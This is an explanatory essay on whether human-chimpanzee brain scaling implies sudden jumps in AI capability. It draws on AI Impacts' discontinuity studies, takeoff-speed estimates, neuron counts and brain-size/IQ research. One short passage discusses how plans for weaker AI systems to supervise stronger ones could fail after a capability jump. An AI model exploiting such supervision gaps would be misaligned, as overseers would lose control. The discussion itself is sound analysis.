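# The primate brain scaling argument for discontinuous AI progress

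## What the argument claims

A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's. The two have the same main parts, and the lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet humans have landed on the moon and chimpanzees have not come close to farming. Some people who think about the future of AI draw an inference from this, called the brain scaling argument. If a brain of the same general kind can do so much more just by being larger, then an AI system somewhat larger than its predecessors might also do far more, and the improvement might come abruptly.

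Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a recent version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. They point out that humans and chimpanzees both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra "engineering" module that would explain the moon landing. They grant that the wiring differs somewhat and that the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main difference they see in gross anatomy is size. They suggest that AI might need only a model three or four times larger to cross a critical threshold, or that it might need a new architecture and a decade of research.

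A fourfold increase in size is a small step in AI. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. That is roughly five quadruplings. If one more quadrupling could do for an AI system what it seems to have done for primates, the change might come with little warning.

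### Jumps and steep slopes

The research group AI Impacts assessed the argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018, last updated May 2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The group cares about discontinuities because some of the most worrying scenarios, such as a single party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, arguably require a discontinuity.

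By a discontinuity AI Impacts means something fairly exact: a particular advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating its past. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose the last record stood at $y_0$ in year $t_0$, progress had been running at $r$ units a year, and a new record $y_1$ arrives in year $t_1$. Then the size in years is

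$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that was expanded until 2020, gives an example. In it, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

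The 2018 review illustrates the idea with computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and publishes ratings. The review reports that in 2007 the top rating rose as much as it would have in a bit over five years at the earlier rate. The same group's later *Historic trends in chess AI* measured the jump as four years of progress and dated it to 2008. It attributed the jump partly to a strong new program, Rybka 3, and partly to a faster computer, which the association began using for some programs at about the same time.

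The size of a discontinuity depends partly on a judgement about what the earlier trend was, as the two figures for chess suggest. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years if one expects linear or exponential growth. AI Impacts also found that a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, fits the same data with no discontinuities of that size. Anyone who calls the rise of humans a jump must also decide what the earlier trend was, but with much worse data, because there is no agreed measure of what hominids could do, let alone a series of records.

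The warships also show that something can rise very steeply without leaving its trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) makes the point with world economic output over the last ten thousand years. The industrial revolution looks sudden on that scale, yet a single hyperbolic curve fits the whole record. By this definition, AI progress is discontinuous only if it switches to a new mode of growth, with a step in what AI can do or in how fast it improves. AI Impacts makes the same distinction when it discusses the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Each round would go only a little faster than the last, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, though people living through it might not notice the difference.

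The distinction matters for some plans to control advanced AI, which rely on weaker systems to supervise slightly stronger ones. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that such plans could work even if progress is very fast, provided the increments stay small, but would probably fail across a jump, because the new system would be too far ahead of its supervisor.

Takeoff speed, a separate matter, is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level or economically important abilities to far greater ones. People use the phrase loosely. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after finding that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something different from what he had assumed. Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, offers one of the more precise measures in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff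 speeds*. He measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them.

Davidson thinks this could take less than a year without any discontinuity. Assuming continuous progress, he put the probability of a takeoff of under one year at about 15%, and of under five years at about 60%. One of his reasons is a comparison with chimpanzees. Perhaps chimpanzees could not do 20% of these tasks even if evolution had optimised them for the work, while humans, with about three times as many synapses (the connections between neurons), can do all of them. In that case AI developers might need to enlarge a model only threefold to go from below 20% of the tasks to all of them, and they could do that smoothly within months. Evidence for a fast takeoff, including this comparison, is therefore not automatically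 evidence for a discontinuity.

### Two arguments from evolution

The AI Impacts review covers eleven proposed reasons to expect a discontinuity around AGI, two of which come from human evolution. The entry on "brain scaling" contains two lines of argument.

The first strand compares species. AI Impacts speculates that brain size may be the main relevant difference between humans and their nearest relatives. If so, a larger brain seems to add a great deal of ability, and developers with an AI system of a given quality should be able to make a disproportionately better one by using more hardware.

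The second strand compares humans with one another. People with larger brains tend to score somewhat higher on measures of intelligence, and anecdotally, differences in human intelligence seem to go with large differences in a few important skills, such as devising new theories in physics. If small differences in brain size cause those differences in intelligence, then the much larger differences in "brain size" possible with computing hardware could lead to very large differences in such skills.

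Davidson associates a 10% larger brain with about five extra IQ points. Tripling a brain takes between eleven and twelve successive 10% increases, so extrapolating this relationship implies a gain of about 60 points. Most of that extrapolation lies well outside the range of healthy adult brain sizes, and a correlation among people need not show what enlarging a brain would do. The relationship is also steady, so the second strand alone gives a reason to think that greater size increases intelligence, but not that progress would be sudden. Any suddenness has to come from something else, such as skills like theoretical physics that may appear only near the top of the range.

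The other evolutionary entry, "hominid variation", makes an argument that does not depend on brain size. Humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways, even though they are close in evolutionary time. This suggests that evolution hit a discontinuity near human-level intelligence, at least in the benefits of intelligence, if not in intelligence itself, and that AI research may hit one too. Richard Ngo begins *Continuing the takeoffs debate* with a version he calls intuitively compelling, which is that humans became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, far faster than anything before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a similar argument from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, "who share 95% of our DNA", lightly suggests a critical threshold in general intelligence.

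The brain scaling argument depends on brain size being the cause, while the hominid variation argument requires only that something small had large effects. If biologists showed that language made the difference and that extra brain tissue mattered little, the brain scaling argument would fail but the hominid variation argument would survive. The hominid variation argument is more robust because it is vaguer, but this also means it does not identify which change to an AI system would bring the jump. The brain scaling argument does identify one, an increase in a quantity that a company can buy.

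AI Impacts nevertheless gives the two a single status because it considers them sufficiently related. Both start from the same few species and the same gap in achievement, and the group's main objection, about what evolution was selecting for, applies equally to both.

### Four premises

The conclusion that a modest increase in the size of an AI system could produce an abrupt jump in ability follows only if four things hold:

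1. Composition: the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, with no new kind of part.
2. Cause: its size explains what humans can do and other primates cannot.
3. Transfer: AI systems gain from size in the same way.
4. Suddenness: the gain arrives as a jump above trend and not as a steep, smooth rise.

If the composition premise is false and the human brain contains some structure that other primates lack, the lesson for AI developers would be to find the missing component, and enlarging the existing ones might achieve very little. Neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts are the best-known evidence on this point. The second strand of AI Impacts' entry hardly depends on the comparison with apes, since all humans share one basic brain design, but it depends on the other three premises just as much.

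Even if the human brain is an ordinary primate brain at a larger size, most of what separates an engineer from a chimpanzee might come from knowledge that people have built up by learning from one another over many generations, rather than from brain size. An enlarged AI system would then resemble a large-brained ape with nobody to learn from, unless its training also supplied that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure about the cause. In the supplement, they suggest that the crucial change might have been communication, abstract concepts, or a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough before the whole worked.

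Facts about primates cannot settle whether the same pattern holds for AI systems. Evolution and then a lifetime of learning shape a brain, while developers train an AI system differently, on far more text than any person could read. Davidson warns that the chimpanzee comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, when humans and AI systems may each be much better than the other at particular tasks. An AI system could improve enormously with size and still lag behind humans at its weakest tasks.

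Yudkowsky and Soares say plainly that our ancestors' brains grew slightly larger and slightly better, one step at a time, but they argue that the results changed suddenly. They compare this to nuclear fission, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. If each neutron leads to fewer than one further neutron on average, the reaction dies out; if it leads to more than one, the reaction runs away. Adding a little uranium can move the average smoothly from just below one to just above it, which completely changes the outcome. If intelligence has a similar threshold, smooth growth in AI systems could also produce a sudden change in what they can do. The fission example shows that such thresholds exist in nature, but whether intelligence has one is disputed, and the human case is most of the evidence offered for it.

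Because the argument needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each can make the whole argument unlikely. As an illustration, someone who gave composition a 70% chance, and each later premise 70% given the ones before it, would give all four together a 24% chance. A discontinuity could still happen for an unrelated reason.

### AI Impacts' verdict

AI Impacts objects that evolution does not appear to have been selecting for the things humans excel at, and that human success may owe more to groups and language than to individual intelligence. It also argues that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of AGI performance.

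The group concludes that the argument "seems weak to us currently". It says roughly the same of most of the other reasons it reviews, but it acknowledges that many thinkers on the topic disagree and considers the question open.

The verdict rests partly on how rare discontinuities are in general. In 2018 the group reported that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress seemed rare on measures that people naturally care about, and it had verified around five. It excluded trivial cases in which something goes from zero to one, such as the number of scooters of a given brand on the first day of production. The later investigation covered 38 trends and found ten events that each clearly produced at least a century's worth of progress at once. Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic in some ways, at about seven thousand years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.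 On average a trend had about one such discontinuity per thousand years of its history. Even that rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. So anyone who expects a large discontinuity in AI needs a specific reason to think AI is unusual, and the brain scaling argument might provide one.

Answers to three questions could change the group's mind. The first is whether individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and how plausible it is that evolution was selecting for those measures, perhaps indirectly. The second is how much of humans' success comes from better individual cognition rather than from a new ability to share innovations across a population. The third is how human brain size relates quantitatively to intelligence or to particular important skills.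 These questions all concern humans and apes, and they bear mostly on the premise about cause. Favourable answers would suggest that brain size has a large effect in primates, but the objection about hardware would still need a separate answer.

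## Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Many neuroscientists have doubted that the human brain is just an enlarged primate brain, because if cognitive ability depended only on brain size, humans should not rank first. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and a fin whale's almost five times as much.

The usual way out was to measure the brain against the body. The encephalization quotient, which dates from Harry Jerison's work in 1973, divides an animal's brain mass by the mass one would expect for its body:

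$$\mathrm{EQ} = \frac{M_{\text{brain}}}{k\,M_{\text{body}}^{\,a}}$$

The constants $k$ and $a$ come from fitting a curve to the brain and body masses of many species. A quotient of 1 means the brain is as heavy as expected. Humans score between 7 and 8 compared with mammals in general, the highest of any species, and over 3 compared with monkeys and apes. Gorillas can outweigh humans, but their brains are about a third of the size.

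*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) points out that capuchin monkeys have much higher quotients than gorillas, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests. The quotient also depends on which species are used to fit the curve. When Herculano-Houzel's group fitted it to primates other than great apes, the human brain came within 10% of its expected size. On that view, gorillas are the outliers, because their bodies are unusually large. But excluding the great apes is also a choice, and they are the animals that the brain scaling argument compares with humans.

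A more basic problem is the assumption that brains of the same mass contain about the same number of neurons, whatever the species. For a long time, hardly anyone had checked this. Textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, but when Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists in 2007, none could cite an original source.

### Counting the cells

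Neurons are hard to count by sampling because they pack much more densely in some regions than in others. Herculano-Houzel and Lent avoided this problem in 2005 by turning the brain into a uniform liquid. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, works as follows:

1. Researchers cut the preserved brain into its main parts, weigh each piece and grind it in a detergent solution. The cells break up, but their nuclei survive. A brain cell normally has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells.
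2. They stain the DNA with a fluorescent dye and shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread.
3. They count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope and multiply up to the whole volume.
4. They add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei to see what share carry it.

For example, if 100 millilitres of liquid held two million nuclei per millilitre and 40% of them carried NeuN, the piece would have contained 200 million cells, 80 million of them neurons. The method misses any neurons that lack NeuN and destroys every connection between the cells.

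The counts showed that brain mass $M$ and neuron number $N$ follow a power law within a group of related species, $M \propto N^{\alpha}$, known as the cellular scaling rule. Herculano-Houzel gives exponents of 1.056 for primates and 1.550 for rodents, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is $10^{1.056} \approx 11$ times heavier in a primate and $10^{1.550} \approx 35$ times heavier in a rodent. The average size of a neuron, including all its branches, increases with neuron number in rodents but stays about the same in primates.

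The primate rule can also be used to predict neuron count from brain mass. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, gives average brain weights of 1,400 grams for humans and 390 grams for chimpanzees, a ratio of about 3.6. Under the primate rule, the human brain should therefore have about 3.4 times as many neurons as the chimpanzee brain, compared with only 2.3 times as many under the rodent rule.

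Herculano-Houzel's group fitted the primate rule without any human data, so the human count could test it. The table compares the rule's predictions for a 1.5 kg brain with the averages that Azevedo and colleagues reported in 2009 for four men. The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, and the cerebellum, at the back, helps coordinate movement.

| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
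| Neurons, whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Other cells, whole brain | 46 billion | 112 billion | 85 billion |
| Neurons, cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons, cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The total number of neurons in the human brain is only 7% below the primate prediction and about seven times the rodent prediction, so humans clearly belong with the other primates in this respect.

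The cortex fits the rule much less well, with 36% fewer neurons than predicted. Herculano-Houzel's description of it as "slightly below expectations" seems generous. The shortfall still counts against the idea that humans have a special surplus of cortical neurons.

It also changes the size of the step from ape to human. Chimpanzees have six or seven billion cortical neurons, so humans have about two and a half times as many, though the human brain is more than three and a half times as heavy. The neuron ratio might be even smaller, since Pittella lists a 2023 study that used the isotropic fractionator on 43 people and found an average of only 10.2 billion cortical neurons, about one and a half times the chimpanzee number.

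The figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain is also less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, uses the data from four brains to calculate a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. Lent's laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, and Goriely finds no clear explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure and stresses how difficult post-mortem research is, but recommends using neuron estimates cautiously.

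This dispute does little to weaken the composition premise. The women's brains averaged 1,291 grams. For that mass, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule about 11 billion. The women's count was 17% below the primate prediction. Goriely's broader worry is that counts for other species have the same sampling problem. The exponents are probably not accurate to three decimal places, but the gap between primates and rodents is far too large for that imprecision to close.

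The second strand of AI Impacts' argument concerns larger-brained people, so it matters whether the rule also holds among individuals. Herculano-Houzel warns against assuming that it does. In the five women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest. But *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports on 94 Danish brains studied with stereology, an older method that counts cells in a sample of thin slices and scales up. The women's brains were lighter on average than the men's and had about 16% fewer neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Five brains are too few to outweigh that result, so the question seems open.

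### Elephants and whales

Brain mass is most misleading as a guide to neuron count when the animals are distantly related. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion.

In 2009 Herculano-Houzel speculated that elephants and whales might have far fewer neurons than humans despite their enormous brains. For elephants, this was right about the cortex but wrong about the whole brain. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.6 billion cortical neurons for an African elephant, about a third of the human number. But the elephant also has roughly 250 billion neurons in its cerebellum, about 45 for every one in its cortex, which gives it about three times as many neurons as a human in total. Neuron counts therefore put humans first only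 if they are limited to the cortex.

Whether humans have the most cortical neurons depends on which estimates for whales are used. Stereological studies have estimated 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbor porpoise and over 37 billion in the pilot whale. Using the same method, Walløe and colleagues report averages of 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. If these estimates are right, a pilot whale has more cortical neurons than anyone in the human sample.

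Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think these are badly wrong. They used the isotropic fractionator to count the neurons in the right half of one minke whale's brain, dividing the cortex into 148 blocks, and doubled the result. The cortex was well over 1.5 times as heavy as a human's but had only 3.2 billion neurons, close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for non-primate mammals predicts.

They attribute the difference in neuron counts to too little sampling in the earlier study of minke whales. That study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, which they estimate is less than one neuron per small frame examined. Other brain cells are much more common in whales, so the same frames should have captured enough of them, and the two studies roughly agree on their numbers.

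This is fairly convincing for the minke whale, although the evidence comes from a single animal. It is less convincing for the pilot whale, which belongs to a separate branch, the toothed whales, that includes dolphins and porpoises, and whose new estimate of 3 billion comes from a formula. Humans probably have more cortical neurons than any whale or dolphin, but someone should put a pilot whale's brain through the same procedure.

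### Differences other than size

A brain could have the expected number of neurons and still distribute them unusually. The most popular candidate for a region with an unusually large share is the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, which is important for planning and abstract thought. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is more developed in humans.

In 2016 Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compared humans with seven other primates and found that the prefrontal region held about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and in the other primates. In a press release that Neuroscience News published as *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, Vanderbilt University called this "the final nail in the coffin" of the theory that human evolution selectively enlarged the region.

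That was premature, because none of the seven primates was an ape. They were two macaques, a baboon, a marmoset, a galago, an owl monkey and a capuchin, so the study could not show whether anything changed between apes and humans. The review *The prefrontal cortex* describes work by Smaers and colleagues in which prefrontal area grows in step with other cortical areas across most primates, but faster in great apes and faster still in humans. It also reports that the prefrontal share of grey and white matter is about 1.2 to 1.7 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. In 2025, *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* also found larger frontal regions in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques after adjusting for whole-brain size.

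The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Gabi and colleagues' main result is about the share of neurons, while the studies that find enlargement mostly measure volume or surface area. *Parallel trends in cortical gray and white matter architecture and connections* reports that neurons are sparser in the human prefrontal cortex than in the rhesus monkey's, which leaves more room for their branches and connections. A region with sparser neurons can take up a larger share of the brain without containing a larger share of the brain's neurons.

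Estimates of the prefrontal cortex's size also depend on where researchers draw its boundaries. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* counts everything in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, as prefrontal, and finds 10% of the cortex's grey matter there. Brodmann's much older map assigned 29% of the human cortical surface to the prefrontal cortex. But the choice of boundary cannot be the full explanation, because Gabi and colleagues also found that human prefrontal volumes were about what one would expect for the number of cells.

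The volume studies probably offer better evidence on how humans compare with chimpanzees, since they include chimpanzees. Even so, a share 1.2 to 1.7 times as large is a change in proportions within a brain that is three or four times larger, and other primates have the same region. The language areas may have changed more. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution*, a 2026 review, cites measurements showing that the two parts of Broca's area, which is important for producing speech, are 6.6 and 6.0 times larger on the left side in humans than in chimpanzees. They therefore grew nearly twice as much as the brain did.

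There is also evidence that human brain size had an unusual evolutionary history. Researchers who study how traits evolve usually correct for the shared ancestry of closely related species, which makes them non-independent evidence. Herculano-Houzel deliberately leaves this correction out of her scaling rules. The 2026 review cites a comparative analysis in which brain mass rises with body mass to the power 0.23 among great apes and 1.10 among hominins, the human branch of the family. At those rates, doubling body mass goes with a brain 17% heavier in great apes and more than twice as heavy in hominins.

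The review takes this as a sign that natural selection favoured larger brains in our ancestors. That could well be true without affecting the composition premise, because a brain can evolve to an exceptional size in an exceptional way and still have the normal composition for a primate brain of that size.

### Cell counts and wiring

The differences that seem hardest to reconcile with the premise are in how neurons connect. According to Pittella, cell bodies take up less of Broca's area in humans than in great apes, and neuropil, the mesh of branches and synapses between them, takes up more. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links Broca's area to regions for understanding speech, is well developed in humans and much reduced in chimpanzees. Brain scans of 91 people and 78 chimpanzees also showed a characteristic twist of the two hemispheres in humans but not in chimpanzees. Some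 asymmetries are older, though, such as an area for understanding language that is larger on the left in all great apes, including humans.

Claims that the human brain has special kinds of cell look weaker. Some researchers have suggested that Von Economo neurons are unique to humans, but Herculano-Houzel cites later work that disputes this.

The isotropic fractionator cannot show how a brain is wired, because grinding up the tissue destroys the wiring. At most, it gives the average size of a whole neuron, including its branches. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compare this to counting the stones in a bowl of peaches. If there are fewer stones, the peaches must be bigger, but the count does not show which part of the peach grew. They state that neuron density cannot be used to infer how the branches scale. Two brains could therefore match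 in every count and still have quite different circuits.

Ordinary primate scaling itself changes how the cortex is wired. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel reports that the number of cortical neurons with long-range connections through the white matter grows only as $N^{0.841}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in the cortex's grey matter. Their share therefore shrinks as $N^{-0.159}$. Humans have two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, so this share should be about 14% smaller in humans, and the human cortex should rely more on local connections.

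"Scaled-up" fairly describes the human brain's parts and, roughly, its number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel allows that particular anatomical arrangements may contribute to human cognition along with the number of neurons. The human brain's pattern of connections differs from a chimpanzee's, and nobody knows what an animal could do if it had more neurons than a chimpanzee but exactly the same pattern of connections.

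## Does brain size explain what humans can do?

Among living primates, species with larger brains tend to do better on cognitive tests. The best-known evidence comes from psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues. In 2006 they pooled many laboratory studies and found that some groups of primates did better than others across a wide range of tasks, with great apes at the top. They then compared eight measures of brain size to see which best predicted this general ability in non-human primates. *Bigger Is Smarter!*, a 2007 press release from Deaner's employer, Grand Valley State University, reports that whole-brain size and neocortex size were good predictors, but measures that corrected for body size were not.

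Later studies mostly support this. MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species and found that absolute brain volume predicted performance best. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) used data on 421 animals from 41 species. An experimenter hid a reward under one of three cups and let the animal choose 0, 15 or 30 seconds later. Larger-brained species chose correctly more often, while the encephalization quotient made no clear difference. In the 11 species with at least ten animals each, the share of correct choices rises by 12 or 13 percentage points on the fitted line for each tripling of brain mass. Larger-brained species also did better when there was no delay, so the test probably measured attention as well as memory.

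One reason to be careful with these results is that primates with large brains usually have large bodies too. Deaner thought some correction for body size was probably necessary. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1999 study of 12 primate genera in which the animals had to unlearn a rule that had earned them a reward. Performance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with brain size and 0.87 with body size. The paper also cites an analysis in which general ability evolved at about 0.15 standard deviations per million years, while brain size barely changed. If that is right, something other than size must often have made primates cleverer.

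Some studies find no effect of brain size. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* found that neither absolute nor relative brain size predicted how well lemurs did on a social task, though it compared only six species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* is harder to reconcile with the brain scaling argument. It found that Old World monkeys, which include baboons and macaques, performed comparably to great apes on a broad set of tests of physical and social cognition, despite having much smaller brains.

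### From baboon to gorilla to human

A steady relationship between brain size and test scores does not explain why humans are so far ahead of other apes. Herculano-Houzel suggests that the relationship may not be steady. Because neurons work in combination, ability might grow exponentially with their number, or jump once the number passes some threshold. We can test this roughly with her own figures, which show that a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human has about three times as many as a gorilla. Gorillas are probably cleverer than baboons, but the difference in what they do is much smaller than the difference between gorillas and humans, who farm and write.

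This rules out the simplest rule, in which every tripling of neurons multiplies ability by the same amount. It does not rule out exponential growth. If a baboon has $n$ neurons, a gorilla has $3n$ and a human $9n$, so the second step adds three times as many neurons as the first. Under an exponential rule, where $A$ stands for ability,

$$\frac{A_{\text{human}}}{A_{\text{gorilla}}} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{gorilla}}}{A_{\text{baboon}}}\right)^{3}.$$

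For humans to be a thousand times as capable as gorillas, gorillas would have to be ten times as capable as baboons. Capability has no agreed unit, but the test results for monkeys and apes do not look like a tenfold difference.

The exponential rule has even stranger implications for people. The step from baboon to gorilla adds $2n$ neurons, only 22% of the human total. Roughly one person in a hundred has a brain that much larger than average. If neuron counts rise in proportion to brain size, these people should surpass the average person by as much as gorillas surpass baboons. Larger-brained people may not have proportionally more neurons, but neocortical neuron counts differed about twofold among the Danish brains described earlier, and nobody has reported that people with the highest counts are vastly better thinkers.

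A threshold somewhere between gorillas and humans would fit all of this. But humans are the only species known to have crossed it, so a threshold anywhere in that gap would fit equally well, and we can't tell from the comparison where another might be.

### Brain volume and IQ

The evidence on differences among people is much better, because researchers have scanned and tested tens of thousands of them. The first study to use MRI scans, published in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ in 40 college students. Larger samples have given lower correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples totaling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It also repeated the analysis under many choices about which studies to include and how to combine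 them. Most reasonable choices gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37.

Two large studies used volunteers from UK Biobank, a British health research project, so they are not independent. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019), whose analysis plan was registered in advance, found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence test scores in 13,608 people, after controlling for height, ancestry and other factors. The test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to as much as 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) combined four tests into a measure of general intelligence and found a correlation of 0.276.

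A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. The link is weak and might not be causal. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, could improve both brain growth and test scores.

Comparing siblings removes many such explanations, because siblings share parents and usually a home. Earlier sibling studies, each with fewer than 100 people, had found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher on intelligence tests. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples and found a correlation within families of 0.18 for brain volume among 1,022 people and 0.19 for head circumference among 2,698, after correcting for measurement error.

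Genetic evidence also suggests that a larger brain raises intelligence. If it does, gene variants that enlarge the brain should usually raise IQ, but variants that raise IQ need not enlarge the brain, since they could work in some other way. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) describes results with this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume had an effect in the same direction on IQ, but only 151 of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ had an effect in the same direction on brain volume. The pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, though the actual cause may be something correlated with volume, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

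This is decent evidence that size has a small effect, but it also shows that much else matters. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that the mathematician John von Neumann was well over twice as scientifically productive as an average person of his day, though his brain does not seem to have been twice as large.

### Extrapolating to a brain three times as large

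Davidson's figure of five IQ points for a 10% larger brain can be checked against these studies. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If brain volume has mean $V$ and standard deviation $s$, and its correlation with IQ is $r$, then a brain 10% larger than average goes with an expected gain of

$$15 \times r \times \frac{0.1\,V}{s}.$$

Cox and colleagues report a mean brain volume of 1,168 cubic centimetres with a standard deviation of 111, so a 10% increase is about 1.05 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.24, that corresponds to a gain of 3.8 IQ points. Nave and colleagues report a gain of 0.17 standard deviations in test score for each extra 100 cubic centimetres of grey and white matter, which is 3.0 points for the same 10% increase.

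The table extends each figure to a brain three times as large in two ways. Davidson's method adds the same number of points for each successive 10% increase in size, and tripling takes about 11.5 such increases. The alternative assumes that each extra cubic centimetre adds the same number of points, so tripling adds 20 times as many as the first 10% increase.

| Source | 10% larger | Three times larger, equal gain per 10% | Three times larger, equal gain per cubic centimetre |
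|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 5 points | 58 points | 100 points |
| Cox and colleagues | 4.4 | 50 | 87 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | 3.8 | 44 | 76 |
| Nave and colleagues | 3.0 | 34 | 60 |
| Lee and colleagues, siblings | 2.8 | 33 | 57 |

Davidson's starting figure is reasonable, though toward the high end, and may even be about right. The standard deviation of 111 includes the difference between men's and women's average brain volumes, which the correlation from Cox and colleagues leaves out. Using the standard deviation within one sex, which is nearer 91, raises their estimate to about 5.3 points.

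The extrapolation is much less certain than the starting figure. The two methods give similar answers for people whose brains differ in size by 10 or 20%, so the data give little reason to prefer either method, but the answers differ by more than 70% for a tripled brain. Such a brain would be 21 standard deviations above the mean, and Nave and colleagues found that the relationship seems to weaken or vanish among the largest and smallest brains in their sample.

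The IQ scale causes another problem, because a score ranks someone among other people rather than measuring an amount of ability that one could keep adding to. A score of 160 already corresponds to about one person in 30,000.

Running the calculation backwards is a useful check. A chimpanzee's brain is about 72% smaller than a human's. If each cubic centimetre has the same effect on IQ, shrinking an average human brain to that size would lower IQ by 27 to 36 points, to about 64 to 73, using the figures from Pietschnig and colleagues and from Davidson. Most people who score in that range can hold a conversation and learn practical skills from others, which is far more than a chimpanzee can do. This extrapolation is no safer than the other one, but it suggests that either size matters much more among smaller brains or the human brain has other advantages.

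### What larger brains cost

In 2013, Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known proponents of the brain scaling argument, wrote that the fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees "tells us very little" because most of the differences between the two species are almost certainly algorithmic, meaning they lie in how the brain processes information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, the process would probably have taken much less time.

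He nevertheless thinks the growth of the brain is informative, because the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or muscle. Over time, natural selection should balance these uses, so that a little more energy adds about the same benefit wherever it goes.

Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking were of little use, or more neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink and free the energy for something else. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper or more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

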